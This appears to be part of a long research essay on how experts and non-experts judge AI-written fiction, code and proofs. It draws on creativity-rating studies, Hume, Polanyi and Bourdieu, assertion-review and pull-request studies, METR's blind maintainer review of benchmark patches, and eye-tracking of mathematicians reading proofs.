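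The match between the two groups of profiles and readers' expertise has the same weakness. No reader appears in more than one of the five datasets, since their reader counts add up to exactly 101, so an apparent difference between readers could be a difference between texts. The 80-word synopses contained fewer than two kinds of rhetorical device on average, compared with about ten in the stories from *The New Yorker*, so business students had little chance to show a taste for rhetorical variety. Likewise, a critic who preferred Pron's synopses for their plots would look sensitive to emotional tone, because Pron's synopses also differ from GPT-4's in tone.

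The split among the creative writing students is better evidence that the groups reflect differences between readers, because all the stories came from the same prompt. But each student read only 13 of the 65 stories. Applying the method to experts and lay readers of the same texts would be a more convincing test, and the data for this are available from the experiment with imitations of famous authors.

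### Poets, writers and students rating the same work

Psychologists compared how experts and non-experts judge the same texts long before AI could write fiction. They used the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Each expert works alone, without a rubric, and rates how creative each work in a set is compared with the others. Researchers average the ratings and treat the result as the best available measure of creativity.

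Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether ordinary students could replace expert raters. They had 205 college students each write a science-fiction haiku in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The poets also gave much lower ratings, but that alone would not lower the correlation, which depends on whether the two groups favored the same poems.

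Experts and students agreed much more closely on short stories. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) compared ratings by ten published writers, most of them with an MFA or a doctorate in English, with ratings by 106 students. Both groups rated 203 stories that college students had also written in ten minutes, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.71. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the ratings have in common, about 5 percent for poems and 50 percent for stories.

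Random disagreement among the students can't explain the low figure for poems. Any ten students agreed with each other rather poorly, but the average over all 106 was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1. The poets' reliability was 0.83. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without this noise:

0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) = 0.24

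The students therefore had a common taste in poetry, but it had little to do with the poets'.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students agree with experts more about stories than about poems because they read more fiction than poetry. Another possible reason is that a haiku contains little to judge, whereas anyone can see when a story is muddled or unfinished. But familiarity seems to matter. In an earlier study they cite, gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed with experts almost equally well on poems (a correlation of 0.78) and stories (0.77).

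A modest amount of training may be enough for people to judge stories much as experts do. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had 41 "quasi-experts" rate the same stories. These were English teachers, students training to teach English or primary school, and students who did research on creativity. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the professional writers' ratings. For random groups of ten ordinary students, the correlation averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. The comparison somewhat favors the quasi-experts, since an average over 41 people is less noisy than one over ten, but the separate groups of nine to twelve quasi-experts also agreed closely with the writers.

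These were amateur stories of very uneven quality, which probably made agreement easier. Current AI models rarely write a muddled paragraph. When every text is fluent and complete, judges must choose based on less obvious qualities, which experts and lay readers are most likely to disagree about.

### A trained sense or a social marker

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume argued that some people have better taste than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

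Hume argues that the tasters had detected something real that the others could not taste. Literature rarely offers proof like the key, so he proposes a substitute. If a critic can state a principle, show that it holds in examples the doubter already admires, and then show that it applies to the disputed passage, the doubter should admit to having missed it. The experts' reasons often have this form. For example, someone who doubts that Gemini's imitation of Roxane Gay is repetitive can count the repetitions.

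Hume thought that good critics need good sense, delicate perception, practice, comparison between many works and freedom from prejudice. He also accepted that some disagreements would remain, since a reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age. His story of the wine tasters also leaves room for disagreement, because the key on a leather strap found in the barrel proves that the wine tasted of leather and iron, but not that such a wine is worse.

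The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained why experts may be unable to state everything they detect. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example that people can recognise one face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he had argued that people learn skills such as wine tasting and medical diagnosis through long practice with a teacher. Rules help, but only someone who already has part of the skill can apply them well. "Show, don't tell", a slogan of American writing programmes since the 1940s, is a rule of this kind. The sentence about yogurt that an expert praised in the Ernaux imitation works even though it tells rather than shows.

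If Polanyi is right, examples should teach taste better than definitions. A small study that Kaufman and colleagues describe fits this prediction. Five people with backgrounds in psychology looked at drawings along with artists' ratings, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 and 0.90. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so these people might have agreed with the artists without any training.

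The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering account of taste. *Distinction* (1979) drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, which asked, among other things, what music they liked and what would make a beautiful photograph. The answers varied with education and social class. People with more education were more willing to say that cabbages or the bark of a tree could make a beautiful photograph, while people with less tended to prefer subjects such as a sunset. Bourdieu argued that a taste for form over easy pleasure shows others that a person has had the time and schooling to acquire it. On his account, people who absorb this taste early experience it as natural and so can't state its rules either, but that doesn't mean they perceive anything more finely than other people do.

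Bourdieu's theory predicts much of what the literary experts said. They valued a difficult, idiosyncratic voice over a text that is easy to follow, and difficulty keeps outsiders out. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that an MFA "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way", and that many students arrive having read the same books. But if expert taste were only a sign of belonging to a literary elite, we would not expect trainee primary-school teachers to agree so closely with published writers. It would also be hard to explain how an expert can find a weakness in a text that others can then see for themselves.

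Both accounts can be partly right, because they fit different parts of a judgement. Hume and Polanyi are more convincing about what experts detect, and Bourdieu about how they weigh it. For example, an expert can recognise Kant's voice in the narration, but their belief that this makes the text worth rereading may come from their social circle.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into separate questions. For *Art or Artifice?*, the study with stories from *The New Yorker*, the researchers wrote 14 yes-or-no tests of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, and three experts applied them to each story. According to the summary by Marco and colleagues, the human stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, compared with 30.0 percent for Claude 1.3's stories and 27.9 percent for GPT-4's. The experts also ranked the stories in groups of four, and put the human one first in 89 percent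 of the groups.

The tests therefore captured a difference that the experts also saw when they judged each story as a whole. But the difference was easy to capture because the comparison was between some of the best magazine fiction available and stories by models from 2023. Two good stories might pass the same tests and still differ a great deal, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how well a story does something. The tests also don't replace expertise, since a judge still has to recognise the qualities they list. And experts can agree without a rubric. The ten writers who rated students' stories by their own sense of creativity reached a reliability of 0.92.

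Rubrics may even favour AI. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes judging a 2024 short-story competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which students could use AI. Park, who teaches English there, and two other literary scholars read 41 entries without knowing how the students had produced them. They later learned that 16 were by people alone, 4 by AI alone and 21 by people working with AI. All four stories by AI alone scored in the middle of the field.

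Park's explanation is that AI is good at what rubrics reward, such as tidy organisation, description and realistic dialogue. While reading, the judges cared most about voice, style and what Park calls the "pulse of life", and it is hard to imagine a yes-or-no test for the last of these. Still, the AI stories did as well as many human ones, even though the judges were looking for that quality. Most of the students had been writing creatively for less than a year, and many of their stories followed the same familiar patterns as the AI's, with a clear moral and a neat resolution.

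All three judges were also certain that the odd phrasing in "Being Ashore is a Trap" came from AI, but the student had written the story without AI, over 15 to 30 hours. It follows a detective among sea creatures who boast about going ashore and end up cooked with ginger and green onions. The story that sounded more natural to Park, about two people watching golden leaves fall, was written entirely by AI. Park concludes that telling human and AI writing apart is virtually impossible, but one student competition is far too little evidence for that. The mistake does show a difficulty for any rubric that rewards natural prose, because strangeness can be a fault or the point of the story, and three experienced readers got it wrong.

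### Learning from editors' changes

If experts can't fully explain their taste, researchers can collect examples of experts using it. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained models on AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited. They used 1,000 of the 1,282 paragraphs for training and the rest for validation and testing. They assumed that each edited version was better than its draft, so every edit gave them a comparison without anyone having to state a rule. The writers had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Edits have an advantage over choices between two AI texts, because both texts may be bad and the judge has no way to say so.

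The researchers trained some models to pick the better of two paragraphs and others to predict a score. They tested these models on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, most of which came from experts. The best trained model picked the preferred text 74 percent of the time. General-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did little better than chance and were especially bad when a human wrote one text and an AI wrote the other. Those models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

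In a further test, nine experienced writers judged new AI texts that the trained model had scored. They agreed with the model 66 percent of the time, and 72.2 percent of the time when its scores for two texts differed by more than a point. In the experiment with imitations of famous authors, two experts agreed with each other at least 70 percent of the time. The texts were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the model may not have been much worse than a second expert.

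The model probably learned to penalise the habits of AI prose. Earlier work by the same team had found many clichés, overwritten sentences and unnecessary explanations in AI writing, all of which an editor can cut. In one example from the paper, a language model without this training compared a passage by Annie Ernaux with an AI version of the same restaurant scene, and preferred the AI version for its clarity, flow and emotional depth. The narrator of the AI version announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", the kind of over-explaining that two experts had criticised in an imitation of Ernaux.

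Edits also reveal little about plot or whether a story is worth telling, because the paragraphs had only 150 to 400 words. Removing the faults from a dull paragraph may still leave it dull. The model could also have learned to recognise AI prose and score it lower, which would give the right answer in many of the comparisons for the wrong reason. This would not help with the 300 test comparisons between two human texts, but those are only 6 percent of the total.

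The edits also came without reasons, so they record some of the experts' taste without explaining it. To give some of the models explanations to learn from, the researchers collected five examples from two professional writers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest in the same manner. A model trained this way can justify its choice fluently, but it learned to do this mostly from Claude's guesses about why a writer had changed a sentence.

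### When experts find out that they preferred AI

A few weeks after judging the imitations of famous authors, 21 of the 28 experts gave hour-long interviews. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had sent each of them 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the expert's own, and in the other five, the expert had preferred the AI excerpt to another writer's. Many of the experts were shaken. One, who had believed they could recognise AI writing, was "pretty horrified". Another said that "you want to always be picking the person", and a third began to doubt their own grasp of language.

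The news looked worse than it was because the AI had won in all 15 of the chosen pairs. An expert who usually preferred the human excerpt would have seen none of those choices. The pairs also mixed fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted, and the experts had preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7 percent of the pairs with prompted models. Their loss of confidence is therefore poor evidence of how often their taste failed, if it failed at all.

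One expert admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier piece over the more original one. Lay judges gave the same reason for their choices. Another expert pointed out that with short passages and no context, the first reaction often takes over and favours whatever seems smoother. Perhaps experts need time and a whole story to apply their taste, and judge more like lay readers when they have to compare ten pairs of short excerpts. Several experts also decided after the interview questions that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. If they are right, blind comparison could not have measured what they care about, but it is a little suspicious that they decided this just after losing the contest on style.

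The other explanation is that the AI passages were good. The experts agreed on the quality of fine-tuned text more closely than unreliable judges would have, with a kappa of 0.67. They also gave specific reasons before they knew who had written what. In a fine-tuned imitation of George Saunders, a man sits in a car in his dead uncle's garage, eating biscuits, listening to traffic reports and justifying to God his plan to kill a politician. All three experts preferred it to the human version. One thought the biscuits and the appeal to God made the man's moral conflict personal, another liked the slightly ludicrous tone, and the third thought his string of rhetorical questions sounded like hyperventilation. Anyone can check these observations against the text, and they don't become false because a model wrote it. The model had trained on Saunders's books, so it is not surprising that it could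 reproduce what trained readers admire in him.

This second explanation fits most of the evidence better. The experts had believed they could recognise AI writing and that it would be worse than human writing. The experiment gave them good reason to drop both beliefs, but a reader who is wrong about who wrote a passage can still be right that it is good. The admission about readability suggests that some choices were careless, and a second blind reading could have shown which ones.

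But the experts' agreement does not prove that their standard is right, because they had similar training. One of them compared "the homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes. A model trained on authors those programmes admire may have learned the features that their graduates take as signs of good writing.

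## How does programming experience change the judgement of AI code?

Among people who can program, more experience does not clearly help them spot errors in short pieces of AI code. It does seem to change how they check code and what they do when it fails. Maintainers also reject much AI code that passes its tests. These findings come from separate studies with different code and questions, so they do not form a single scale from beginner to expert.

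### Business users looking for flaws

Many people now have AI write code that they never read. For example, they ask a question about their sales figures, a model writes and runs a program, and they see only the result and a description of the method. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such users can find the mistakes. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

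Each participant reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from an imaginary TV company. The language model Llama-3.1-70B had written the code and the descriptions, and the researchers had corrected any descriptions that did not match the code.

Virk and Liu did a lot to make participants suspicious of the AI. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

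Even so, the participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales did not account for holidays, and most participants missed the omission, though anyone in marketing might be expected to think of holidays. The model's search for ways to increase sales covered only levels of spending that the company had tried before, and nobody objected.

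Participants were better at noticing errors in a description than omissions. To notice an omission, a judge needs their own idea of what a good analysis would contain. The marketing staff had some of the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to an unfamiliar kind of text.

The layout of the text may also matter. One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the model tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the AI's method into clearly separated steps, and eight of the nine people who saw this version noticed. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did. But a difference this large between groups of nine would occur about one time in eight even if the two layouts worked equally well. On four of the other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws.

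No data scientists reviewed the same analyses, so the study cannot show how many more flaws an expert would have found. It does show that a warning and a financial incentive are not enough to make lay judges reliable checkers.

### Programmers judging assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true at that point in the program and stops the program with an error if it isn't. Programmers use assertions to test functions, and some researchers hope that people could review a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code. That would work only if people could tell correct assertions from wrong ones.

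Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description, working code and an AI-written assertion about its result. An assertion counted as wrong if it would reject at least one correct result.

The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the wrong ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

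The most deceptive assertion was for a function that takes two lists, `a` and `b`, and returns the elements found in both, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter variable names, it looked like this:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with a list of every element of `a` that is also in `b` and occurs exactly once in the result. Both 1s in `a` meet these conditions, so that list is [1, 1] and the program stops with an error. The `count` condition appears to remove duplicates, but it can't because it counts occurrences in the result, which never has duplicates.

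Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right. This was the largest gap for any function, but each figure comes from only about a dozen people. The pattern reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where 82 percent recognised that the wrong assertion was wrong and 18 percent recognised that the correct one was right.

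Some assertions came with an explanation in plain English, but even accurate explanations did not make the programmers significantly better at judging the assertions. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent with no explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and accurate explanations was. Incomplete explanations also raised confidence, from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. Perhaps programmers who read a simple explanation felt they understood the code and stopped examining it.

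Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of AI predicted accuracy. In the experiment with proofs, by contrast, mathematicians caught far more of the clear mistakes than undergraduates did. But the programmers were 27 years old on average and most had one to ten years of experience, so the sample included few veterans. Everyday programming may also give people little practice at this kind of logic puzzle.

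How people checked seems to have mattered more than experience. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong. They often worked through an example that would make the assertion fail, but usually only after they had begun to suspect it, so they tended not to check wrong assertions that looked right in this way.

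The researchers suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions. But the experiment included no assertions written by people, so these programmers might have accepted a colleague's mistakes just as readily.

### What people say about AI code and how they check it

"Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language, running what the AI produces and asking for changes, often without reading the code. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who do this, in three groups of 54. Non-developers had no training in programming, novices had done courses, tutorials or small projects, and professionals wrote or reviewed code as part of their work. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median ratings for some of the statements.

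| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe-coded software is often fragile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It is hard to maintain or extend | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI code is sometimes clean and well structured | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

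Only the last two rows show a statistically significant difference. The groups had similar opinions of AI code, but the non-developers more often asked the AI to fix its own errors and more often gave up. When asked separately how often they check AI code before using it, about 45 percent of the professionals said "always". The novices' most common answer was "often", and only the non-developers included people who never check. The groups may also mean different things by "checking". A professional may read the code, while someone who can't read it may run the program and see whether it seems to work.

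The groups' similar opinions are weak evidence that they would judge a particular program alike. Participants rated AI code in general, and anyone who follows the news can agree that such code is often fragile without being able to find the weak point in a program. Professionals were also more likely to have used AI for work, and non-developers for hobbies.

When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long and how much people had been coding, with and without AI, the three labels no longer predicted who checked or debugged the code. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often and relied less on asking the AI again. This suggests that practice matters more than job title. However, these findings rely on self-reports, and the labels were rather unstable. Of the 96 participants whose answers could be compared with their answers from four weeks earlier, 25 had put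 themselves in a different group.

Pull requests are evidence of how people judge code in practice. Someone who submits one has decided that the code is ready for others to look at, and a reviewer may disagree. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, examined 22,953 AI-assisted pull requests by 1,719 people. They measured experience as a person's total commits (saved changes to code) divided by the age of their account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared the less experienced half with the more experienced half.

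Pull requests from the less experienced half changed 1.47 times as many files and drew 4.52 times as many review comments. Their acceptance rate was 31 percent lower, and they took 5.16 times as long to resolve. Even for documentation, projects accepted 75 percent of pull requests from the less experienced half and 93 percent from the more experienced half.

Asdaque and colleagues also read the 15 pull requests for new features by less experienced authors that had the most comments. A recurring problem was code that worked but did not fit the rest of the project. In one case, the author wrote a feature for handling user feedback and then struggled to make it comply with the project's privacy rules.

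The measure of experience is crude, because a senior engineer whose company keeps its code private would count as a beginner. The more experienced half may also include more project insiders who can approve their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by AI agents, attributes part of the gap in merge rates between human and AI work to people merging their own unapproved pull requests. Asdaque and colleagues also did not compare their results with those of beginners working without AI, whose pull requests have always needed more review. The figures show that experience still matters when people use AI, but not that AI has widened the gap between beginners and experienced programmers.

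Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a software library for building terminal windows. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes a kind of contributor he calls a "Promptsplainer". When a maintainer points out a flaw, this person pastes the comment into a chatbot and sends back its reply. The contributor never judges the code, so the maintainer has to do all the judging. Non-developers in the survey described a similar habit, but they had no maintainer to catch the errors.

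### Maintainers compared with automated tests

A March 2026 METR study measured how much maintainers' decisions to merge code differ from the results of automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader tests the patch.

Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the 500 problems. Of the 296 AI pull requests, 265 had passed the automated grader. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the grader was too strict. These 31 covered 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems.

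METR did not tell the maintainers where each pull request came from. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, but on old versions of their projects, where the usual automatic checks no longer ran. METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which helped the AI.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, again without saying where the changes came from. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. On average, they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to an acceptable pull request, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

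If maintainers refuse a third of good human work, a model should not lose points for failing to reach 100 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems and maintainers accept 25 of them. The unadjusted gap is 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 raises it to about 37 percent, which reduces the gap to 23 points. Averaged over the five models, the actual gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it.

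The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on only 47 human changes, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be anywhere between 54 and 80 percent. In the invented example, that would put the adjusted gap between 14 and 29 points. The gap would be substantial anywhere in that range, so the main result still holds. However, METR's published margin of error for the 24.2 points leaves this uncertainty out, so the exact figure is less certain than it appears.

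Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the recent Anthropic models.

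METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. The trend went the other way for scikit-learn.

METR warns against treating the results as a fair comparison between AI and people. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the 47 human changes were the final versions. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. METR claims only that a test score can make the models look more useful than they are, not that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

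The study compares experts with tests, and no novices reviewed the patches, so the 24-point difference does not measure the effect of programming experience. Students might have rejected many of the same patches for being hard to read, or accepted nearly all of them because they worked. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so there is no kappa for the maintainers either, and the 68 percent is the only indication of how consistent their verdicts are. A study in which several maintainers and several student programmers reviewed the same patches, without knowing the source, could measure both the effect of experience and the agreement among maintainers.

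### Why a maintainer might reject working code

A small invented example shows how code can pass its tests and still be unwelcome. A shop needs a function that adds up the prices in a customer's basket. The programmer has written two tests. An empty basket should cost 0, and a basket with prices of 2 and 3 should cost 5. One model writes this:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

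Another writes this:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    try:
        for i in range(len(prices)):
            if prices[i] is not None:
                result = result + prices[i]
    except Exception:
        return 0
    return result
```

Both functions pass both tests. A beginner might well prefer the long version because it seems prepared for anything that could go wrong. A maintainer would probably reject it because it handles errors by hiding them. If a price is missing, the long version skips it and the customer gets the item free. If another part of the program passes on a price as text ("3" instead of 3), Python can't add it to a number, and the long version returns 0 for the whole basket. The short version stops with an error in both cases, which is annoying, but the programmer learns that something is wrong. With the long version, the shop might find out weeks later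 from its accounts.

Another test could catch the hidden errors. But the maintainer also objects that the long version takes nine lines to do what Python's built-in `sum` does in one, and no ordinary test would catch that. Everyone who reads the code later has to work out whether the extra lines are there for a reason. The maintainer weighs the extra checks differently from the beginner, and also notices what happens to the shop when they take effect, which the beginner may miss.

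*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 people who review code, found similar reasons. Of the 158 who explained why AI pull requests were harder to approve than human ones, 41 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as its business rules or earlier technical decisions. Another 29 percent mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 27 percent mentioned needless complexity, duplication or trouble with later maintenance. Unlike METR's maintainers, these people were thinking of code they knew was AI-made, which may have made them more critical.

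An excellent programmer who has never worked on scikit-learn can see that a patch is verbose, but not that it duplicates a function in another file. Maintainers therefore have two advantages, general experience and familiarity with the code base, and METR's study can't separate their effects.

Software that scores code quality is a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement. Pylint, for example, checks Python code for style problems and likely errors. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI pull requests meant to tidy up existing code. Projects merged 73.5 percent of them, including many that introduced new Pylint warnings. Maintainers may have judged those warnings unimportant, or never looked at them.

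*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had dismissed as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. Most of the dismissals came with no explanation, and the reasons maintainers did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me". Dismissals without a clear reason might reflect tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described, prejudice, or simply a volunteer's lack of time to write to a stranger. METR's blind review is more informative about maintainers' reasons, because they could not simply reject whatever carried an AI label and had to explain each refusal.

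### Results for newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in METR's study, came out in September 2025. In June 2026, Cognition, a company that makes AI coding agents, published a harder benchmark called FrontierCode. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped build its criteria, which are meant to show whether a maintainer would merge the code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest set of problems, at 13.4 percent.

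The 13.4 percent figure is not evidence that models have got worse since METR's study, because Cognition reported it for the hardest problems, while the human solutions in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. A score based on maintainers' criteria may also differ from a maintainer's own verdict, and Hyrax gives no acceptance rate for human work as a comparison. If maintainers would accept only two-thirds of good human solutions to these problems, 13.4 percent would correspond to about 20 percent on METR's adjusted scale. Still, the result suggests that a newer model can fall far short of maintainers' standards when the work is hard enough.

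Everyday reviews show a smaller gap. *Merged, Not Measured* compared human and AI pull requests in the same projects and found that someone other than the author approved 53 percent of the human pull requests and 35 percent of the AI ones. Projects merged approved human and AI pull requests at the same rate. These reviews were not blind, and people and AI agents may have taken on different tasks.

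de Icaza has seen the standard rise. He estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he now receives involve AI. Early AI fixes for SwiftTerm, he writes, were "surface-level band-aids over deeper terminal state bugs", and over the past year they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. His complaint about the early fixes resembles the difference between novices and experts in the physics experiment. The patch dealt with the visible symptom, while he was looking for the cause. One maintainer's impression is not a measurement, but he has known this code for seven years and can tell when a fix addresses the real problem.

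### Is AI code really harder to maintain?

Maintainers turn down clumsy code partly because they expect it to cause work later. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI causes more work later, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI or help from the original author.

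The new developers took about as long to extend the AI-assisted code as the other code, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to understand. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells this measure. Completion time, which does not depend on CodeHealth, also differed little. In the first phase, developers who used AI had finished about 31 percent faster at the median.

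This is good evidence against the view that any use of AI makes code harder for the next programmer to change. It is weaker evidence against the judgement of METR's maintainers. The experiment took place in late 2024, when an assistant mostly suggested code and a developer decided what to keep. Those developers may have rejected the code that a maintainer would have objected to. The models in METR's study worked alone, and nobody improved their patches before the review. A single extension to one application is also little evidence about a project that hundreds of people change over many years. The maintainers could be right about unsupervised AI code even if supervised AI code causes no problems.

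Evidence from code that projects have already accepted is less favourable to AI. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI pull requests. Reviewers may have missed more faults in the AI code, as the programmers missed wrong assertions, or the agents may have had tasks that were more likely to need corrections. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote about 70 percent of the fixes to it, so some projects may also be accepting imperfect code because repairs now take little effort. If so, maintainers' standards are already changing, and they might now accept a patch that METR's reviewers sent back for its quality.

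## Who can tell whether an AI proof is correct?

Undergraduates miss many clear mistakes that research mathematicians catch, even in short proofs. AI systems now write proofs about specialised research questions, and often only people working in the same narrow field can check them. With a formal proof, people usually need to check only the statement and its definitions.

### How students and mathematicians read proofs

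In the eye-movement experiment by Inglis and Alcock, 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University judged six short arguments with no time limit. Three contained a clear mistake, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it | Undergraduates who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake (1) | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Clear mistake (2) | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
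| Clear mistake (3) | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
| Debatable (1) | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Debatable (2) | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| Debatable (3) | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |

The undergraduates rejected the clearly wrong arguments about as often as the debatable ones, 26 times out of 54 compared with 28 out of 54. The mathematicians rejected the debatable arguments 18 times out of 36.

One of the debatable arguments goes straight from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n". The step is correct because 3 is prime, but the argument doesn't include that reason. Five of the mathematicians accepted the argument and seven didn't. Inglis and Alcock suggest that in cases like this some mathematicians may have overlooked a problem, or mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof can leave to the reader. The second explanation seems more likely here, because a research mathematician is unlikely to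 miss the gap in such a short argument.

The two groups took about the same time overall but divided it differently. The undergraduates spent 55 percent on formulae and the mathematicians 45 percent. Both groups spent a total of roughly six minutes on the formulae in the six arguments, so the difference came from the extra time the mathematicians spent on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from the line before.

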